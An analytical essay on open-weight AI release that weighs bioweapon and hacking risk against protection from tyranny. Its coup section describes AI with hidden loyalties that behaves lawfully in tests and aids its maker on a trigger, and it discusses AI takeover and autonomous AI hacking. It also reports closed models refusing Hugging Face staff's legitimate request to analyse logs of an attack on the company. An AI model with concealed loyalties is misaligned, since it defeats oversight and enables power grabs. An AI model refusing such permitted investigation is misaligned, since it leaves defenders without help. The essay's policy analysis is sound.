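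The main objection to marginal risk is that many small increases add up. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was at the start. Because each release also raises the baseline against which the next is judged, no developer has to answer for the total increase.

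The objection is sound, but it applies to governments more than to developers. One company cannot undo what others have published, so it can reasonably ask what difference its own model makes. A government writing a rule for every company should compare a world with all of these releases to a world with none. In practice, governments have no settled way of doing this. Zhang notes that British and American bodies have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have not clearly set out when they would use it.

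The risk added by an unguarded open model also depends on closed models, and grows as their safeguards improve. In the computer-based study, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that closed models were poorly guarded in mid-2025. Several companies tightened their safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

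Open models have since overtaken the models used in both novice studies. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the open model as equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 got 74.5 per cent right, against 83 per cent for the best closed model in the comparison. So anyone can now download a model that is probably at least as helpful as the ones that made novices four times as accurate. CAISI did not measure this directly, because its biology test recorded how often and in how much detail a model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

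More generally, developers' tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe, as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. A team that fails to get dangerous help from a model may not have tried the right method, and if the model is open, other people can keep trying for years.

### The record of past attackers

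Biological attacks by cults and individuals have killed very few people. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, even though it had plenty of money, its own laboratories and trained scientists. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the army's biodefence programme.

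This record supports two opposite conclusions. Aum may have failed because its members lacked the right knowledge, in which case a model with expert knowledge might have made them far more dangerous. But if the cause was poor practical work and a chaotic organisation, better advice might not have helped. The anthrax letters slightly favour the first explanation, since the one attacker with real expertise managed to kill. Still, three cases can't settle much, and none of these attackers had anything like a modern model.

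The record also suggests that few people try. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This shows how readily people remove safeguards when they want to, but far fewer people want to start an epidemic. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment, but he doesn't estimate how many of them are patient and competent, or would choose a pathogen over a gun. The number of copies of a model also matters, since one competent attacker could be enough.

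### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. He estimated, "with a lot of uncertainty", that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping them all closed with good safeguards. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for models at roughly this level, and it had just said that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached it.

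"In expectation" means the figure is an average over all possible outcomes. The actual number would be zero in nearly every year, and the average comes mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, whose death toll Greenblatt puts at about 30 million. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent.

An increase of 0.1 per cent would give only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would take an increase of about 0.33 per cent, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. Alternatively, the remaining 70,000 could come from rarer and much deadlier outbreaks. Greenblatt has these in mind when he says that a few extreme events account for most of the expected harm. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have. All of this is judgement,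 as he acknowledges.

Commenters on his post challenged the estimate from both sides. One asked where the 0.1 per cent came from and thought it too low. Another pointed out that the security expert Bruce Schneier's contest for imaginary terrorist plots produced plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage, yet real terrorists hardly ever attempt them. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of would-be bioterrorists substantially reduces the risk, but he was not confident that it would prevent a small number of slightly competent attempts, and his estimate requires only a few of those.

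He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the harm from the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release would match that. Yet he argues that people whose main fear is humanity losing control of AI should not campaign against releasing these models. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so he thinks even a modest reduction in that risk would probably outweigh the deaths.

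A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with small ones. If so, companies could publish small models and withhold large ones while preserving most of the benefit to safety research. Greenblatt accepted that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, though he expects researchers to use larger models as their tools improve.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not describe a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, some 40 times the toll Greenblatt assigns to COVID-19, and a chance of a fraction of one per cent a year is nowhere near "extremely likely". The models Greenblatt describes would cause a terrible loss of life without threatening civilisation. He expects the danger to grow once AI can speed up research into new biological weapons. A Type-1 vulnerability would require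 a weapon much worse than any natural disease.

The comparison case, a world with no open models of this kind, may also be out of date. Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that o3, in the hands of a skilled user, had already reached the level in question, and the best open models are now stronger overall than o3 was. The 100,000 deaths would result from having such models in the open at all, so the first release would cause most of the harm and the next would add much less.

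### Attacks on computers

Evidence of real attackers using open models comes from hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's computer security agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software written for authorised security testing, which lets an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. They run it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to closed models. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

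Criminals use open models, but the agency did not separate attacks that used them from attacks that used resold closed models. Its statement does not show how many attacks would have happened without open weights.

The NCSC said that the tools are faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, but that they exploit no new weaknesses and give attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack. They also make a lot of noise on a network, so they are easy to detect for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

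AI that makes work faster and cheaper can still do a great deal of harm where a shortage of skilled labour had been the limit. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the joint British and American test concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a first foothold. Many small businesses, schools and clinics probably fit that description. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that attackers need less skill because an AI agent can write and run the necessary programs on demand.

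Hacking is nevertheless a poor model for a pandemic. Attacks on computers happen every day, so defenders can count them, see which methods work and fix the flaws. Most victims recover by restoring their data and repairing their systems. An engineered epidemic might happen once, with no smaller attacks beforehand to learn from, and each person infected could infect others before anyone knew of the attack. A society could sensibly accept some extra hacking in exchange for open models, but not extra epidemics.

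The comparison has limits, because an attack on a hospital can kill, and a wave of attacks on power or water systems could do damage that restoring from backups would not repair. AI models' hacking ability is also still rising quickly. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could have a model that capable by about mid-2027.

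Official statistics can also give late warning, even of something as visible as hacking. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November British officials were still saying experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the same agency described an increase that had begun in September. The lack of any known AI-assisted epidemic is even weaker evidence of safety, because such an event would be rare even if the risk were serious.

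### How well the evidence supports each premise

| Premise | Biological attack | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps an unskilled person | Well supported for written and computer-based tasks | Well supported |
| The help survives the practical steps | Doubtful for the models of mid-2025, unknown for current ones | Well supported against weakly defended systems |
| Open release adds to what is available | Likely, but the amount depends on the baseline | Likely, but nobody has measured the share due to open models |
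| Some people would use it | Very few past attempts; the future number is a guess | Observed |

Nearly every step of the argument holds for hacking, but the result is not mass killing. A biological attack could kill on that scale, but two steps of the argument for biology rest largely on judgements about how much a current model helps with laboratory work and how many competent people would try.

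A laboratory trial with current models could largely settle the first of these. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 would look cautious if the trial showed novices finishing several times as often with AI, and too high if it repeated the 2025 result. No experiment can count the people who would start an epidemic if they could. That number matters less as models become more capable, because one such person with a sufficiently helpful model would be enough to start an epidemic.

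## One attacker is enough, but resisting tyranny takes many

One person with a sufficiently helpful AI model might start an epidemic, but bringing down a dictator takes many citizens, even if they all have the same model. The difference is in how individual acts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer used this distinction to classify shared goods into three main types.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to illustrate three kinds of public good. If everybody adds stones and only the wall's overall strength matters, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, the least diligent builder determines everyone's safety, and the wall is a weakest-link good. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good.

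In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks recounts Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast, and once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Hirshleifer thought of best-shot goods as contests for one overwhelmingly important prize, which one person's effort might win for everybody. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, 2015) gives the example of deflecting an asteroid, where one successful interception protects the whole planet.

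Many goods fall in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The good is a plain sum if every weight is one, and a weakest-link good if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Safety from AI misuse moves from the sum toward the weakest link as attacks become more destructive. Safety from hacking is close to a sum, because each break-in adds its own damage. Safety from a contagious germ is close to a weakest link, because a thousand careful holders of a model can't make up for one who releases the germ.

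Protection against tyranny is better described as a threshold good, which yields its benefit only once total contributions pass a certain level. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) gives the example of a lockdown, which fails to contain a disease if it is too short or includes too few people. Similarly, a dictator can close one defiant newspaper, but may not be able to govern if the courts, unions, city councils and half the civil service all refuse to cooperate.

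Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. An islander who skimps on a dyke floods their own land too, so nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Rich neighbours can also pay to raise a poor neighbour's dyke. But this optimism assumes that everyone wants to prevent the flood, and Bostrom's apocalyptic residual consists of people who want to cause a catastrophe.

Varian finds that adding people to a weakest-link system, whose reliability depends on its least careful member, makes it less reliable when some people find effort more burdensome than others do. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. If everyone is identical, the size of the group makes no difference. The danger of many people holding a model therefore comes from the differences among them, and the people who can download a public model file are about as varied as humanity.

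### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose that n people could use a model for an attack, that each has a probability p of succeeding in a given year, and that none of them influences the others. The chance that a particular person does not carry out a successful attack is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does is that number multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attack is therefore

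1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, each holder's chance of attacking in a given year, is one in a million. With nine holders, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, the chance of an attack is about 0.0009 per cent a year. With a thousand holders it is 0.1 per cent, with a million it is 63 per cent, and with three million it is 95 per cent. Bostrom makes the same contrast. He writes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, there is little cause for alarm while only a handful can.

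The one-in-a-million figure here is only an illustration. It is not the same as Bostrom's similar figure for people whom no punishment would deter, because most of those people would never attempt an attack, and most attempts would fail.

For public weights, n is the number of people who could get the model and run it, or rent a machine that can, not the number of downloads. Hospitals and software companies that download a model add almost nothing to the danger, while somebody planning an attack can download a copy at any time. The risk therefore arrives almost as soon as the developer publishes the weights, and it barely depends on how popular the model becomes.

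The formula leaves out how bad an attack would be and any effort to prevent one. A defender with many places to protect is at a disadvantage. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) models a contest in which the defender must hold every target and the attacker needs only one. The defender does as well as if there were a single target and the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of targets. With equal budgets, the defender succeeds half the time when there is one target and 5 per cent of the time when there are ten. To succeed half the time with ten targets, it needs ten times the attacker's budget.

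### The chance of enough resistance

For tyranny, imagine a country with 100 organisations that could obstruct a would-be dictator, who fails if at least 20 of them resist. Each resists with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance of success is the sum, for every k from 20 to 100, of the probability that exactly k resist:

Σ C(100, k) q^k (1 − q)^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations out of 100. If q is 0.1, the resistance succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. If q is 0.2 the figure is 54 per cent, and if q is 0.3 it is about 99 per cent.

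A modest change in each organisation's readiness can therefore turn almost certain defeat into almost certain victory. This is a good argument for open release if a downloaded model makes each organisation somewhat more able or willing to resist, but whether it does is a separate question. The same sensitivity counts against open release if the ruler has a better model. If the ruler's AI raised the number of resisters needed from 20 to 35, the chance of success at q = 0.3 would fall from 99 per cent to 16 per cent.

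Real organisations watch one another, and few want to resist alone. In the extreme case where all 100 act together or not at all, the chance of success is q. Compared with acting independently, this raises the chance from 0.2 to 10 per cent when q is 0.1, but lowers it from 99 to 30 per cent when q is 0.3. Organisations also differ in importance. An army counts for more than a magazine, and a competent dictator would start with the most dangerous organisations.

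Nobody would know beforehand that the threshold was 20, but this may matter less than it seems. In the experiment in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty about the threshold did not affect how much people contributed when their contributions were added together. It was especially harmful in the weakest-link version, where others could not make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges helped in both versions, but people living under a dictator may not be free to make them.

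### The most optimistic developer decides

Publishing a model is itself a decision that one party can make for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects all of them. In one of its examples, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild European rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

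The problem arises even if everyone means well. Suppose several developers each estimate the net benefit of releasing a certain model, and each releases it if its own estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average but have random errors, with a standard deviation of one unit. If the release would do one unit of net harm, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is usually too high when there are many. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake follows the same formula as the chance of an attack, and is about 50 per cent with four developers and 82 per cent with ten.

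The effect is weaker if developers make the same mistakes, as they may when they read the same studies and run the same tests. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16 per cent regardless of the number of developers. But differences in motive increase the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral presents open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI, and that Meta has favoured them on ideological grounds. A developer with its own reasons to publish may go ahead even if it correctly estimates the harm to others, so better information would not stop it.

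Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence, hold a majority vote, or require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. One of their calculations assumes that the true benefits of possible projects vary about as much as the errors in judging them. In that case, a member of a group of two should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 units, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds 1. A majority vote also does well in their calculations, but a vote among developers able to release a model would exclude everyone else who might suffer from it, as well as anyone who had decided that such models were too dangerous to build.

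Even with national laws, the same problem arises between countries. If each country decides whether to allow open models, the most permissive one sets the rule for all of them, as the US government found with Kimi K3.

The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group acts too rarely. Requiring every major government to approve a release would therefore err towards secrecy, just as the present situation errs towards publication. If releasing a model is beneficial, the freedom to act alone helps, because one developer can publish even if the others are too cautious.

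History gives some support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so biased towards conformity that the curse partly corrected the bias. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession. The Ellsberg case is especially relevant to open models because he exposed what a government was hiding, and defenders of open models fear that kind of secrecy. But a leaked history does not give every reader a new ability, whereas released weights give one to everyone who uses them.

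### How far the asymmetry holds

Attackers influence one another, though the formula assumes they act independently. Bostrom, like Greenblatt, thinks one spectacular attack could inspire others. Copying does not change the chance of the first attack, but it makes attacks cluster. If a million holders still produced one attack a year on average, but in bursts of ten, only about one year in ten would see any attack, instead of nearly two in three, though the bad years would be far worse. This clustering would lower the risk from a germ that needs only one release.

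Attackers who share an aim might also leave the work to one another. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which any one attacker's success is enough, and only one member of the attacking group is active. The defenders still have to stop that attacker.

Most holders lack the motive for an attack, and most of the rest lack the means. An attacker usually has to complete several stages, and failing at any one of them stops the attack. If there are five stages and an amateur has a one in ten chance at each, only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. A supplier who refuses an order or a neighbour who calls the police can stop the attack alone. But modest help at every stage compounds, so if AI doubled the chance of success at each of the five, the whole attack would be 32 times as likely to succeed. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models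 found no such effect.

One good vaccine or software patch can protect everyone, which makes its discovery a best-shot good. The formula for attackers also gives the chance that at least one of many researchers finds a cure, and wide access to good models might increase the number looking. But people also have to use what researchers discover. Polio vaccines have existed for decades, but *COVID-19 Activities* notes that eradication has failed because Afghanistan and Pakistan have not vaccinated enough people. Similarly, a patch protects only the computers that have it installed.

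Brooks points out that even on Anarchia nobody depends entirely on the laziest neighbour, because each owner can build a dyke around their own land. He gives the example of two people sharing a square island. If they cooperate, they need a wall four side-lengths long. If one of them walls off their own half first, the two need five side-lengths in total, so separate protection takes more wall but works. Similarly, a bank can secure its own computers whatever other companies do. The equivalent against an epidemic is a sealed border or a private stock of protective equipment, which would be expensive and far from reliable.

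Central oversight can also fail at a single point. If one authority can monitor or stop everyone's use of AI, a ruler who captures it can turn that power against them all. The risk of capture grows over the years, just as the risk of attack grows with the number of attackers. An authority with a 1 per cent chance of capture each year has about a 40 per cent chance of being captured within fifty years. Keeping models closed also requires every company that holds dangerous weights to protect them, since one theft could make a model available to everyone.

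### What follows without knowing the probabilities

Some conclusions hold whatever the true probabilities are. If one bad holder of a model can kill millions, the good character of the average holder is little reassurance. The danger from public weights begins almost at once, while any help against tyranny comes only after many organisations have learned to use them. If releases are harmful on balance, developers who decide separately will release models too often.

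However, the need for many resisters can also be a reason to spread models more widely. Doubling the number of potential attackers can at most double the chance of an attack, but doubling the number of potential resisters can multiply the chance of successful resistance many times over. If at least 20 organisations must resist and each does so independently with probability 0.3, going from 50 organisations to 100 raises the chance of success from about 8 per cent to 99 per cent. This suggests giving capable models to a few hundred courts, newspapers and universities instead of to everybody, which would keep the number of potential attackers small. But somebody would have to choose the recipients, and a government that meant to stay in power would choose organisations that supported it.

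Whether open release is worth the risk depends on how bad each disaster would be and on probabilities that nobody has measured. If there are a million potential attackers and each has a one in a million chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is 63 per cent. It falls to 0.1 per cent if each attacker's chance is one in a billion.

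## The case for spreading capable models as protection against tyranny

Open release protects people from tyranny only if downloaded models help them more than they help their rulers. The strongest argument that they do has five premises:

1. Every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse it.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could replace most of those people, including soldiers, officials and informers.
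3. Whoever alone holds such AI therefore escapes the check that refusal provided.
4. If many citizens and organisations also hold capable models, they regain some of that check.
5. No other safeguard does this as well.

If all five premises are true, governments have a strong reason to let developers publish capable models, although the danger of attacks might still outweigh it. Many critics of open release accept the first three, so the dispute is mostly about whether spreading models is a good remedy.

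### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

In the late 1980s, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. A state that depends on so many people is vulnerable if they stop cooperating. In August 1991, the coup plotters who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

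*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could remove this check. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and describes three developments that would make a coup easier.

One danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single person. Thousands of soldiers might refuse an unlawful order, but armed drones follow whichever commands their software puts first. A president could press the armed forces to build drones that put presidential orders above the law, and the forces might deploy them without proper safeguards for fear of falling behind foreign armies. The president could also start with the civil service, using loyal AI to watch opponents, censor them and produce propaganda until it was safe to ignore the courts.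 Strikes would then achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work, and even the president's own supporters could be replaced.

Another is secret loyalty, where somebody who controls a model's training could make it behave lawfully in every test but still help its maker when an opportunity came. The head of an AI company could have loyal AI systems build the same hidden loyalty into each new model, including models later sold to the army, without any other person knowing. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears.

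The last is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might reserve the best models for themselves and run millions of copies to design new weapons or hack into the army's existing drones and robots. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Research on coups, summarized in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), helps explain why so few people can be enough. It finds that military units look for visible signs of who is in control and who has support before deciding whether to comply. If so, AI might help a coup without replacing any soldiers, for example by flooding the army's networks with false reports that other units have already changed sides.

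The same paper raises a difficulty for the second premise. Rulers have always needed and feared their armies, and AI would make them dependent on the companies and systems that supply it, including the people who maintain the software and run the data centres. But a ruler could bribe or threaten a few hundred engineers much more easily than a few hundred thousand soldiers, so the premise still holds if AI greatly reduces the number of people whose cooperation matters.

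AI will probably not replace these groups all at once. Software can already do much of an informer's work by reading messages and searching camera footage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that democratic governments have also greatly increased their spending on AI surveillance. Soldiers are harder to replace because an army of machines needs factories, fuel and repairs that people still mostly provide. A ruler may therefore be able to watch everyone years before being able to do without human soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the end point, in which an automated army and police force, totally loyal to a dictator, suppress any uprising.

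### Sole possession

The third premise requires one group to have much better AI than everybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains how a small lead could become that large. If two groups grow exponentially along the same curve, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. But if the growth rate keeps rising, as it might once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the ratio increases.

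The gap in power between two groups can grow even if the lag in time between them stays constant. Suppose each group's power is inversely proportional to the time it has left before some future date, and the leader's date comes a year before the follower's. When the follower has ten years to go, the leader has nine and is 10/9, or about 1.1, times as powerful. When the follower has two years to go, the leader has one and is twice as powerful. When the follower has 1.1 years to go, the leader has 0.1 and is 11 times as powerful. No real group's power could follow this curve to the end, where it would become infinite.

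The AI market is concentrated, but it is far from being controlled by one company, and rival providers can still restrain one another. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces. The estimate is cited in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article by an employee of the open-model developer Reflection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that concentration alone doesn't show that people will be permanently disempowered, and that anyone predicting this has to explain why the existing means of correction would fail.

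Some critics think exclusive access already exists. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument of Davidson and colleagues to Glasswing, a coalition through which Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to powerful models. The post accepts that the intentions appear genuine but argues that exclusive access is risky even without malice. That is true, but a coalition is considerably safer than a single owner, because to seize power its members would have to conspire, or one would have to deceive the rest.

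Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the online course and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case against concentration. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to set safety standards for the most advanced models and possibly license their developers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore have to deny the public access to the full model and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

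People inside the company would keep the full model, which they could retrain, study and use to build a better one. Their advantage would grow with each model. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal the weights, bribe an employee, train a rival model or get a senior job at one of the companies. Howard fears that the most powerful technology in the world would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, while ordinary people had only the restricted version.

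Howard put the price of training such a model at around $100 million, which he thought even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Costs have since risen, and *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) puts the full cost of a new leading model in the billions. Far fewer organisations can afford to build one than Howard expected, which strengthens his worry about concentration. It also suggests that expense alone would produce much of that concentration, even without a licensing law.

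Howard compares sharing AI to the Enlightenment's bets on universal education and the vote. Opponents said that ordinary people were too wicked to be free, and they were wrong. He expects most people to use AI to create and to protect, and he is probably right. But the comparison with voting is weaker for malicious people, because others can outvote them in an election but can't overrule what they do with a dangerous model they own.

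### What a private copy gives its owner

The July 2026 letter defending open models makes a more commercial case and never mentions dictators. Nvidia and the other signatories call a handful of closed models "single points of failure", because attackers can breach them and they may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that open models keep customers from being locked into one supplier and spread the gains from AI more widely. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or software that become more valuable when good models are free, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence, but the argument about single points of failure doesn't depend on their motives.

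Six weeks before the letter, the US government had shown how such a failure could happen. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic understood that it was about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the move disproportionate.

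Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable was in use again by August, so this was a modest disruption, not a step towards tyranny. But it showed that a government could use one letter to take a closed model away from customers all over the world, which it could not do with a model they had already downloaded.

A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate requests. In July, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the records because the work looked like hacking. According to the World Economic Forum article, the staff turned to the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

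### Evidence from activists

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from people who oppose governments. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on two years of work with the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents in authoritarian countries. In the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent activists, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela.

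Gladstein gives examples of software that activists made by describing in ordinary language what they wanted: online museums for political prisoners, apps to help the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) claims that such projects now take minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and cost ten or a hundred dollars instead of tens of thousands or more. Small groups that could never have hired a programmer would benefit most.

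Gladstein thinks closed models are too dangerous for sensitive work. A government can demand a user's queries from the company that runs the model, and a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them. Companies that want to stay in business in a country also comply with official requests there. Closed models usually require a card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. Russian officials want still more control and have proposed restricting foreign AI services that don't run on state-controlled infrastructure, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9*.

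A copy on the activist's own device would avoid these problems, but Gladstein admits the approach is at an early stage. Models small enough to run on a phone are not powerful enough for personal agents, which carry out long tasks instead of only answering questions. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some larger open models need specialised hardware.

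The foundation's solution is to rent the hardware. It worked with the company Finite to connect its assistant to a model inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a server designed to prevent the operator from reading what passes through it. Activists can choose this private model or a leading closed one whose developer can read everything they type, so they have to judge which tasks need secrecy.

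This evidence shows that AI is useful to activists, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from open weights. Gladstein does not say which projects used open models and which used closed ones. A closed developer could also give activists privacy without publishing its weights, by running its model inside a sealed environment. But the developer then could not watch for misuse, so giving activists privacy from the developer would reduce safety about as much as letting them run an open model on a rented server.

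Gladstein also does not report that any of these tools made a government back down. His most vivid case, a dissident who plans a protest overnight with a private model and forces the authorities to respond, is imaginary. He helps run the training he praises. A fair test would compare similar groups with and without private models, and count arrests and successful campaigns as well as apps.

Local AI can even put an activist in more danger. The Human Rights Foundation warns in *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* that a badly secured assistant with access to a whole computer could expose everything on it. The police might then get a contact list that the activist had never shown to any AI company. A government that filters the internet can also block the websites that offer models, despite Gladstein's claim that nobody can stop a person from downloading one. Friends would then have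 to pass copies around on disks.

### Rulers can download models too

An oppressive government can use the same public models as its opponents. The Human Rights Foundation replies that rulers already have publicists, banks, designers and investigators, while dissidents typically have none, so AI adds much more to the power of a small dissident group than to a dictator's.

For office work, it is plausible that capable models help a government's opponents more than the government. An opposition party that has never had a lawyer gains more from a passable legal assistant than a justice ministry with a thousand lawyers does. This is much less plausible for surveillance. A shortage of watchers was one of the main limits on police states, and even East Germany's secret police could not read everybody's letters or listen to every conversation. AI removes that limit, because the same model that assists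 a dissident can do the work of millions of informers for the police.

How much open release adds to a ruler's power depends on what the ruler could get otherwise. China can train its own models, so American weights add little to its surveillance. Open weights would considerably help a poor dictatorship that can't train its own, because companies that keep their models closed could refuse to serve its secret police, though not reliably. Defenders of open release can reply that such a government could probably buy a surveillance system from a richer ally anyway, in which case keeping models closed would hurt its opponents more than its police.

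Citizens also still depend on whoever publishes the next model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that people can use a downloaded model but cannot improve on it as a leading laboratory could. The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which could become a large difference in power if progress accelerated. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is giving away its models' weights and selling the technology around them so that other countries come to depend on it. A country that uses Chinese models to escape control by American companies might hand some of that control to companies subject to Beijing.

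### The model nobody publishes

Amodei, writing for Anthropic, objects that open release does nothing about the worst case. He says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army for drones and its security ministry for surveillance. Opening China's other models would make no difference. He wants instead to deny authoritarian states the chips they need to train such a model.

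This objection seems right when the threat is a foreign army with much better AI. A newspaper with a downloaded model cannot stop a fleet of drones, and publishing one company's civilian model would not change whose orders an army's machines obey. Of the three dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe, open release is most directly relevant to exclusive access. It may also help with secret loyalties if researchers can find them by examining the weights, but someone plotting to seize power would be unlikely to publish the military model they relied on.

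But defenders of open release can answer that Amodei considers only some potential tyrants. Keeping chips from China might protect its rivals and could make Chinese surveillance less capable, but it does not protect Americans from their own government or from the companies that hold the best models. Successful chip controls would even increase those companies' lead.

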